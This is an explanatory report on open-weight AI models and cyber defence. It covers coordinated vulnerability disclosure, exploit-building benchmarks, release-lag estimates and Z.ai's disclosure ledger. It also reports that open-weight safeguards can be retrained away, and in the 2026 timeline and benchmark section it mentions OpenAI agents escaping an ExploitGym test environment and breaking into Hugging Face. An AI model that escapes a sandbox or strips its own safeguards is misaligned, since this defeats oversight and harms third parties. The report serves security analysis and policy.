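# Open-weight AI models, cyber defence and the reporting of software flaws

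## Open weights, software flaws and how flaws are reported

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some of these models can now search a program's source code for flaws that attackers could exploit, and write code to fix or exploit them. People who make and test software already have practices for handling such flaws, most of which depend on keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Capable open-weight models make those practices harder to maintain, but also give defenders a new tool.

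### What weights are and who holds them

A language model is a very long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers stored in a file to determine the next piece of text. The stored numbers are called weights. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to improve the model's output on a huge body of examples. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough hardware can run the complete model without the training data.

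Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by researchers from many countries, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use freely. For software security, the most important division is between closed and open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only on its developer's own service, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or shut the account. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is a file that users can keep and run on their own computers.

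People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta restricts its licence and publishes the code for running the models but not for training them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* requires only public source code, and so counts Moonshot's Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

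Whether a model meets the stricter definition of "open source" probably matters less here than it does in research, because attackers and defenders need only the weights to use it. The term's older sense, ordinary software whose code anyone may read, does matter, because outsiders can search that code for flaws, both themselves and with models.

Publishing weights is irreversible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People were soon downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular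 hub for sharing models. A hub can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run and share it. The developer also cannot force a correction on users, since each user decides whether to take the new version.

The other property is that anyone who holds the weights can get around the safeguards developers rely on to stop harmful use, namely refusal training, filters and account checks. They can switch off the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer will not see this happen, because no requests pass through its service.

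Defenders use the same freedom. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending their code to anyone, adapt it to an unusual job, and test it as thoroughly as they like.

### One flaw, from discovery to update

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes six phases that a software flaw passes through: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In an invented example, two volunteers maintain Tarn, a free library (code that other programs use) for opening picture files. A web shop uses Tarn to make thumbnails of customers' photographs, a phone app has its own copy built in, and a Linux distributor ships it to many computers.

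| Date | What happens | Who knows of the flaw | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher finds the flaw | The researcher, and perhaps others who have kept quiet | Every user of Tarn |
| 4 March | She reports it privately | The two volunteers as well | Every user |
| 9 March to 26 April | The volunteers confirm it and write a fix in secret | Also the Linux distributor and a large web host | Every user |
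| 27 April | The volunteers publish the fix | Anyone who reads the change | Everyone who has not installed it |
| 28 April | The flaw's public record appears | Anyone who follows the public list | The same people, minus the quickest |
| 8 May | The web shop updates | The public | Users of the phone app, among others |
| 27 May | The researcher publishes full details | The public, now with a thorough explanation | Users of the phone app, among others |
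| 22 June | The phone app's users receive the update | The public | Owners of devices that nobody updates |

For years Tarn has read the size of each picture from a number inside the file without checking it. A false number makes the program overwrite memory it shouldn't. This mistake counts as a vulnerability only because of what an attacker could do with it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for numbering publicly known flaws, the test is whether a flaw can harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Tarn's flaw easily meets this test because a doctored picture could make the web shop's server run a stranger's commands. The researcher confirms this with a small, harmless exploit (working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability).

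On 2 March the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet. It was already one before she found it, and she cannot know whether somebody else found it first.

She chooses coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details later. She sends her report to Tarn's maintainers, the people responsible for the open-source project, who receive reports of flaws and fix them. According to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, an ideal report contains a stripped-down demonstration, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. The agencies also recommend that suppliers set a time for replying, such as two or three business days. They concede that expectations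 vary for open-source maintainers, and Tarn's two maintainers have day jobs. If they never answered, the researcher could turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If Tarn had belonged to a company with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, she might also have earned money.

The maintainers take until 9 March to confirm the report. Confirming a report takes work. CERT/CC warns that some reports leave out details needed to reproduce the problem, others describe known flaws, and development teams rarely have time to deal with every valid report as it arrives.

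Then the embargo begins, the agreed period when everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. It gives the maintainers time to write and test a fix. Until the fix is released, the embargo protects users only in that attackers may not know where to look. Tarn's maintainers tell the distributor and the web host so that both are ready to ship the update, but each new party makes a leak more likely. In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, details of a flaw in PHP, the language behind tens of millions of web applications, leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due.

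A long embargo also gives others time to find the same flaw. CERT/CC writes, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." CISA and its partners give the same reason for doubting that a long embargo reduces risk. Capable models make code easier to search, so they make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw before it is fixed.

Many finders therefore set a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team of flaw-hunters, gives a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw. If users can get a fix within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes at the deadline. Tarn's researcher adopts these terms. Her deadline is 2 June and the fix comes on day 54, so she publishes the details on 27 May. Under a trial that began in 2025, Project Zero also announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so. The public can therefore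 learn that a product has a flaw long before the details are published.

The flaw stops being a zero-day when the fix is published on 27 April, but it becomes easier to find, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where the mistake was. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, argues that a flaw is fixed for end users only when the update is on their devices. The time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed is the patch gap. It lasts 11 days for the web shop and 56 for the phone app, whose developer has to notice Tarn's new version, rebuild the app and send it out. Willis calls this kind of delay, between a component's maker and the companies that build the component into their products, the "upstream patch gap". The researcher's full explanation is online for the last 26 of those 56 days.

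The public record that appears on 28 April carries a CVE, an identifier for a known vulnerability, so that the distributor, the shop and the makers of scanning tools know they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, an authorised organisation can assign the identifier before disclosure, whether or not a fix exists. It should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the flaw, and must do so within 72.

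A maintainer might prefer to release the fix without mentioning the flaw, hoping that attackers overlook it. CISA and its partners advise against such silent fixes, citing CERT's finding that users are far less likely to install them widely. Attackers also seem less likely to overlook a silent fix now that they can run a model over every published change.

### Where an open-weight model can enter

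A model on its own only turns text into more text. To work on Tarn, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model code, tools and tests and checks its results. With a harness, the same downloaded model can do several different jobs in Tarn's story.

An open-weight model can find the flaw in Tarn. The maintainers could have run one over their own code a year earlier and repaired the mistake before anyone outside knew. A criminal could have found it the same way on a rented machine, where the model's developer would have been unable to notice. Who finds a flaw first depends largely on who looks and can pay for the computing, and a project with two volunteers may have nobody looking.

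An open-weight model could have helped the maintainers reproduce the problem and check for duplicates between 4 and 9 March. Because the model can run on their own machine, the embargoed report would never have had to leave it. But models also write reports, and if forty machine-written ones, some of them mistaken, had arrived in the same week, the maintainers might not have reached the researcher's report for a month.

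A model can write the fix. Every user is exposed during the seven weeks from 9 March to 27 April, and the maintainers know it, so any time saved there is a clear gain. CISA and its partners also want developers to search for other examples of the same class of mistake, which is tedious work that suits a model. A quicker fix does not help the phone app, whose delay has a different cause.

A model can also use the fix to build an attack. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that building an exploit used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, and that models can now do it in hours. If that holds for Tarn, the 11 days the web shop took to update, once fairly respectable, are far too long. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that the flaws models find tend to be exotic and that criminals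 would struggle to use them. If so, faster exploits may not lead to many more successful attacks.

Closed models can do all of these jobs too, but their developers can refuse an attacker's request or at least spot it. Closed models also usually reach a given level of skill first, and the release lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match them. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at under a year. Both figures describe general ability, so the lag in security work could be longer or shorter.

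Defenders can use that time only if they have access to the stronger model. Some developers let selected defenders use a model before the public can. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only before releasing the weights, because nobody can restrict access afterwards.

### Main events of 2026

- **April:** Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, to a small group of partners, as told in International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).
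- **June:** The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.
- **July:** OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an episode mentioned in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.
- **August:** Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3.
- **October:** Serious flaws and breaches came to light within days of one another, and security practitioners named the month "Black October", according to Sundararajan, in *Black October*.

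## How well open-weight models find and exploit flaws

Tarn's researcher found the flaw and then wrote an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, treats these as separate capabilities and points out that an attacker needs both. A defender can do a lot just by finding flaws, if they can demonstrate them well enough to convince the maintainer. Open-weight models are close to closed ones at finding flaws but clearly behind at building exploits, though the gap was smaller in September 2026 than in June.

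A model that can find flaws may still be poor at exploiting them. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6, its closed model from February 2026, could exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled two months later, produced 181 working exploits on the same test.

### Three benchmarks

Most published scores come from three benchmarks, which differ in how much of the work somebody has already done for the model.

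*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. For each one, the model receives the code from before the fix and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The score is the share of flaws it reproduces, which testers check by running the input. Z.ai calls this "vulnerability discovery", which overstates the task, because the model is told that there is a flaw and roughly what is wrong. Some inputs that models wrote for old flaws accidentally triggered different ones, which the benchmark's builders traced to ten zero-days and 17 inadequate patches. A later benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), contains 920 flaws and covers the whole sequence of discovering a flaw, proving it and patching it.

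*ExploitBench* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is much narrower, with 41 flaws, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the vulnerable source code and a set of goals arranged in tiers. The first are to reach the faulty code and crash the engine, later ones are to read and write memory at will, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever the attacker likes. TechInformed counts 16 separately graded capabilities. A model's score is the average share of these it achieves, so it can score 30% without ever producing a complete attack. When the benchmark appeared in May, the open-weight Kimi, MiniMax and GLM models mostly stalled on the lower tiers, along with Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other large closed models got a tier further, and Mythos Preview usually got most of the way to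 the top.

*ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks drawn from real flaws in widely used software. In each task, the model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with unauthorised privileges, often despite the standard defences of operating systems and browsers. Developers report how many tasks a model solves within a time limit. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July was an ExploitGym one.

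### Measuring the release lag

Testers measure the release lag by giving an open-weight model and a series of older closed models the same tasks, looking for the closed model whose results the open-weight model matches, and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, on two kinds of test.

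One kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as exploiting a web application or working out what a compiled program does. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest, while the eight hardest need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

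The other kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to work through alone. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the leading model in security. AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either the technical skill for that step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

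AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models from January to September 2025. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to tune its set-up to them.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' list prices. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' machines, so its real costs may have differed.

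Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in security skill, a lag of about four months. It found the model's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. A study that 4o4-ai summarises, which used seven existing benchmarks and 291 new tasks, estimated that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

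How large a gap in skill a four-month lag represents depends on how fast the closed models are improving. AISI measures this by the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend by a wide margin in April, after Opus 4.6 and before GLM-5.2, so the gap in skill in June was probably much larger than "four months" suggests. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

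### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not repeat it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2's 24.4% but far below the 76.2% that The Decoder gives as the average of the leading US models. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

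Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models do so in six or seven out of ten, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success, so this result matters more for security than the averages do. The institutes call their results preliminary, and they ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, evaluated Kimi K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. In open-ended research against real software, it made progress but produced no verified result. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying reliable over a long task.

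Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but withheld the weights for two weeks. The figures below are Z.ai's own, from its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The ExploitGym row shows the number of tasks solved in six hours, out of the 869 that Z.ai used.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
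| ExploitGym | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3's lead over Anthropic's model is about ten flaws out of 1,507 in a single run, which is too small to be meaningful. Every model in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models well. The exploit benchmarks still separate them. GLM-5.3 solved about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Anthropic's model, but more than three times as many as GLM-5.2. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considers GLM-5.3 better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

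These numbers are less reliable than they look. Z.ai's card labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the same scores to Mythos 5. Fable is the public model, which Anthropic strictly limits for security work, and Mythos is the restricted one. If the card is right, the column may understate what Anthropic's best model can do. Z.ai also describes its own test settings for only some of the models, and the closed models' scores may come from other people's runs with a different harness. Finally, the six hours are partly calculated. Z.ai converted each model's output into time using a typical speed for that model, 115 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's low score may be partly because companies serve it slowly.

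GLM-5.3 has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got the whole improvement from further training. This matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power and expertise can download them and train them further.

Since August, outside testers have mostly used their own tasks, and they broadly confirm that GLM-5.3 is an improvement. In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that such skill is dangerous, so it has an interest in GLM-5.3 looking formidable, but little interest in it looking as good as Mythos. Mythos Preview came out four months before GLM-5.3, so the result also fits the estimate by the US standards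 agency NIST, which includes CAISI, that GLM-5.3 trails the leading US systems by about four months.

GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. Together, these tests put GLM-5.3 near the best closed model of April at building an exploit from a known flaw, but well behind the closed models of September at completing a long attack.

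### Access-control flaws and the harness

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has tested how well models find flaws that nobody has described to them. The test covers one common type, in which an application returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to access it. For example, a web shop has this flaw if it shows order 1001 to anyone who types in that number. Such flaws are hard to spot because the only sign of them in the code is a missing check.

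Semgrep scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a model's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. If an application has 20 of these flaws and a model reports ten, of which seven are real, its precision is 70%, its recall is 35% and its F1 is 47%. F1 is low when either measure is low, so a model cannot score well by reporting everything, which lowers its precision, or by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of, which lowers its recall.

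In June, GLM-5.2 scored 39% with little more than a prompt, according to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one type of flaw, and its later results differed. In those published on 14 August, GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 36.4%. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8% that day and 20.0% eleven days later, in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026). Claude Opus 5, the best of the closed models, fell from 65.6% to 51.0% over the same period.

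A two-point lead means little because the same model's score can move by 12 points between tests. The June result shows that an open-weight model can compete at this task, but probably doesn't show more than that. Even Mythos scored only about 23.7%, below GLM-5.2, though Semgrep had to run it inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and used a different method to match its findings.

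The harness made a larger and more consistent difference. Semgrep's own harness lists every address at which an application answers requests, then gives the model each one with the relevant code. In a similar system from Hacktron, another security company, the model looks for one kind of flaw at a time, then validates what it finds. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, tested Hacktron's system on 15 flaws that the maintainers of Fider, an open-source app for collecting user feedback, had already patched. The patches came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen them. Hacktron's score gives serious flaws more weight.

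| Test | Model | Score in its developer's own agent | Score in a specialised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June, F1 | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Semgrep, June, F1 | Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| Hacktron, weighted score | GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% |
| Hacktron, weighted score | Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% |

In Hacktron's harness, DeepSeek V4 scored 69% and GLM-5.2 scored 60%, both higher than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own agent. A defender with a cheap open-weight model and a good harness can therefore do better than one who gives an expensive closed model the code and asks for bugs. In August, Semgrep ran the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and its recall was 6.5 times as high in the best as in the worst.

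The model still matters. Opus 4.8 gained only three points from Hacktron's harness, and scores within that harness ranged from 20% for the open-weight MiniMax M3 to 89% for GPT-5.5. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both closed models, found a critical flaw that let a stranger take over an account without logging in. Every open-weight model missed it, as did Opus 4.8. Semgrep and Hacktron both sell the harnesses that score highest in these comparisons, which Semgrep acknowledges.

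A harness does not find everything either. The hardest codebase in Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) has 27 known flaws. Five models scanned it five times each and together found eight of them. Semgrep's harness found only two of the other 19. The models tended to spot the missing check in the code for downloading files, a textbook case, but to overlook the same mistake in the code for documents.

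Repeating a scan helped the open-weight models more. GLM-5.2 found 14% of the flaws in an average scan and 22% across all five scans, while Opus 4.8 went from 14% to 15% because it kept finding the same flaws. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that ten runs of a cheap model can beat one run of an expensive one. The low prices in AISI's tests make repeated runs practical for small projects and for attackers.

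### What a lag in months leaves out

These tests partly measure memory. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, and code it had reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of its successes. Such recall would help far less with a private codebase or a new flaw. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing recent flaws, as Hacktron did, but it is hard to avoid in a large benchmark of old public flaws.

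AISI and CAISI also switched off the closed US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions most people can buy have them on. Somebody without special access may therefore get more help with an exploit from an open-weight model that is four months behind than from the closed model ahead of it, so for that person the lag could be close to zero.

Unlike real networks, "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack path its builders put there on purpose. AISI has since built a harder range, a fictional research company with modern protections and no deliberate openings (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed, had taken control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GLM-5.3 is well behind Sol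 on both exploit benchmarks, so it would probably fail too. The new range also had no security staff, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models this summer to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and others. Tenzai's staff are professionals, and their skill and tools presumably account for part of the win.

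Almost all the tests above measure a model working alone. AISI says that a person steering the model could improve its results in the hardened range, but it did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. The release lag does not account for the attacker's skill, though an expert might get far more out of GLM-5.3 than its scores suggest, and a novice might not know what to do with a working exploit.

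## How open-weight developers report the flaws their models find

Tarn's researcher had to report one flaw to two people. A company that runs its model over hundreds of projects may have thousands of flaws to report, to different maintainers for each project, while keeping them all secret. Z.ai publishes a running count of this work on *披露账本* ("Disclosure Ledger"), a website that lists flaws it and its partners have found. It opened the site on 14 August 2026, the day it launched GLM-5.3.

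The front page that day counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had published 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. It rated 107 flaws critical, 990 high, 1,286 medium and 53 low. The 1,097 flaws that Z.ai advertised are the critical and high ones, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) correctly reports. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) and several Chinese reports call the same 1,097 "medium-to-high", which can't be right, because adding the medium flaws would bring the total to 2,383. That total matches the number of secret flaws only by coincidence. The 53 published flaws are not the 53 low ones, since Z.ai rates several of the published ones high.

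Z.ai also calculates that the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years, and the oldest since 1981. The average is surprisingly high, since it would date the typical flaw to around 2000, before many of today's popular open-source projects existed. Outsiders can't check the figure because so few entries are public.

### From scan to publication

The scanning seems to have taken about two months, which works out at roughly 40 flaws a day. Yicai's report on GLM-5.3 lists Tsinghua University, the security company Qi-Anxin and Tencent's Xuanwu lab among more than ten teams that had tested real code with Z.ai since GLM-5.2 came out in June.

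Experts then reviewed and screened the findings and removed duplicates, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Yicai mentions only an initial screening and the removal of duplicates, so it is unclear how thorough the review was. Thorough review matters because a model searching for flaws mostly produces candidates, such as inputs that crash a program, many of which turn out to be harmless or already known. An article on GLM-5.3 by the Italian technology company noze gives figures from the CyberGym research, in which models produced 759 crashes in code that maintainers had already patched. Of these, 35 still happened in the latest versions, and manual checking confirmed nine separate zero-days, or one for every 84 crashes. GLM-5.3 is far stronger than the models in that experiment, but even a ratio ten times better would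 have left about 20,000 candidates to check.

Removing duplicates also saves maintainers work. Teams running similar models over the same popular projects will often find the same mistake, and without this step a maintainer would have to work out that several differently worded reports describe one flaw. However, Z.ai can only compare findings within its own programme, so it cannot check them against what others have reported to the same project.

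The next step is to tell the project. Z.ai said at launch that it was notifying the affected projects. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai has also offered to audit selected projects under a scheme called Open Source Shield, so some maintainers will know that a report is coming.

During the embargo, the front page counts a secret flaw only in its totals, by severity and by the year the flaw was introduced. The six recent entries that name a project are all for flaws that are already public. This gives attackers much less than Project Zero's early announcements do. But outsiders have to trust Z.ai about the other 2,383 flaws, because they cannot check whether those flaws are real, how serious they are, or whether the maintainers have heard of them.

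Leiphone's article on the launch of GLM-5.3 revealed more, describing a weakness more than 40 years old in the design of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. According to Leiphone, a few requests could overload a server, and more than ten million public DNS services were at risk. If the flaw was still secret at the time of publication, attackers could learn from the article which protocol to examine and what kind of weakness to look for. A protocol flaw is also harder to report than Tarn's, because a protocol has no single maintainer and everyone who writes DNS software may need to change their code.

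An embargo is weaker when the model that found the flaw is open-weight, because anyone can run the same model on the Linux kernel, or any other project on the ledger, and find some of the same flaws. They wouldn't find all of them, because results vary a lot between scans and harnesses.

When Z.ai does publish a flaw, the front page shows its title, project, severity and public identifiers. One entry describes a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for low-power wireless networks that could make the kernel keep using memory after releasing it. The flaw had been there for 11 years. All six entries have a CVE, and five also have a number from CNNVD, one of China's national vulnerability databases.

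Z.ai had published only 53 of 2,436 flaws (2.2%), but that is little evidence of how diligent it is, because even Project Zero's 90-day deadline would not have expired for a flaw found in June. If Z.ai applied Project Zero's terms to everything it had reported by 14 August, the last of those flaws would be public by 12 December. The counts had not changed when noze read the ledger on 18 August.

### How much of this the model did

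Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models found the flaws. The ledger also lists the teams that submitted them, and by noze's count Clouditera Security submitted 1,364, or 56% of the total. A laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325, one at Nankai University 212, the security company NSFOCUS 205, and others the remaining 330. Noze concludes that the total measures a disclosure programme rather than a model.

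NSFOCUS built a system around Z.ai's models, using methods from its staff who test clients' defences by attacking them. On CyberGym, the system scored 93.6% with GLM-5.2 and 95.0% with GLM-5.3, compared with 77.2% and 84.5% in Z.ai's own tests. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but NSFOCUS's system added more points to GLM-5.2 than Z.ai's further training did. It also narrowed the gap between the two models from about seven points to less than two.

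The partners also chose which code to scan, and presumably paid for much of the computing. Clouditera submitted almost seven times as many flaws as NSFOCUS, perhaps because it had better tools or simply scanned more projects. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers would have to scan the same projects with the same tools and a different model, then compare the confirmed flaws.

The flaws are still real, and the model may still be useful. If it lets a dozen teams find 2,436 flaws in two months when they would otherwise have found 300, its contribution is large, whoever did the rest of the work. But the ledger's totals can't show how many flaws the teams would have found without it.

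### What suppliers have confirmed

There is good evidence that the projects knew about the published flaws. The Linux kernel team, Apple, FreeBSD and Joomla assign CVE numbers for their own software, and all four have entries on the ledger's front page. They are unlikely to have numbered a flaw they did not know about. But the numbers do not show who told them about a flaw, or whether someone else had reported it first.

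Credits in advisories, the notices suppliers publish about flaws in their products, are more direct evidence. GCVE's *Contributors*, a searchable list of the people credited in such notices, includes two advisories that credit six Tsinghua researchers "using GLM-5.1 from Z.ai". In another advisory, Broadcom, which owns VMware, thanks a group with five of the same names for reporting a flaw, but does not mention a model. Axios lists VMware projects among those affected by the flaws listed in the ledger, so the reports may be connected, but the credits do not confirm this.

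Microsoft has also credited a researcher who used Z.ai's models. Its acknowledgements include "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai", according to 爱范儿's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (October 2026). Microsoft names a finder only after confirming the flaw and agreeing how to handle it. Chen had already topped Microsoft's annual ranking of outside researchers five times, so the credit shows that an expert can find real flaws with GLM, but it is little evidence of what the model could do without him. He joined Z.ai at about the time Microsoft published the credit.

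These cases show that suppliers receive and act on reports from people using GLM. For the 2,383 secret flaws, the evidence that maintainers know about them is Z.ai's own statement. Silence from maintainers wouldn't prove much about whether they know, since an embargo applies to them too.

### Chinese and EU law

Z.ai is a Chinese company, so Chinese law limits whom it can tell about the flaws its models find. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, require a company that supplies software or hardware in China to report a flaw in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The regulations encourage, but do not require, anyone who finds a flaw in another company's product to report it to the state. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier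 has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's supplier.

Z.ai and its partners are finders for most of the flaws on the ledger. They may tell a foreign maintainer, and the regulations don't require them to tell the ministry first. This changes when they sell a product that contains the flawed code. For example, a Chinese company whose product contains the Linux kernel has to report any kernel flaw that affects the product. Tencent builds a lot of open-source code into its services, so it is probably often in this position.

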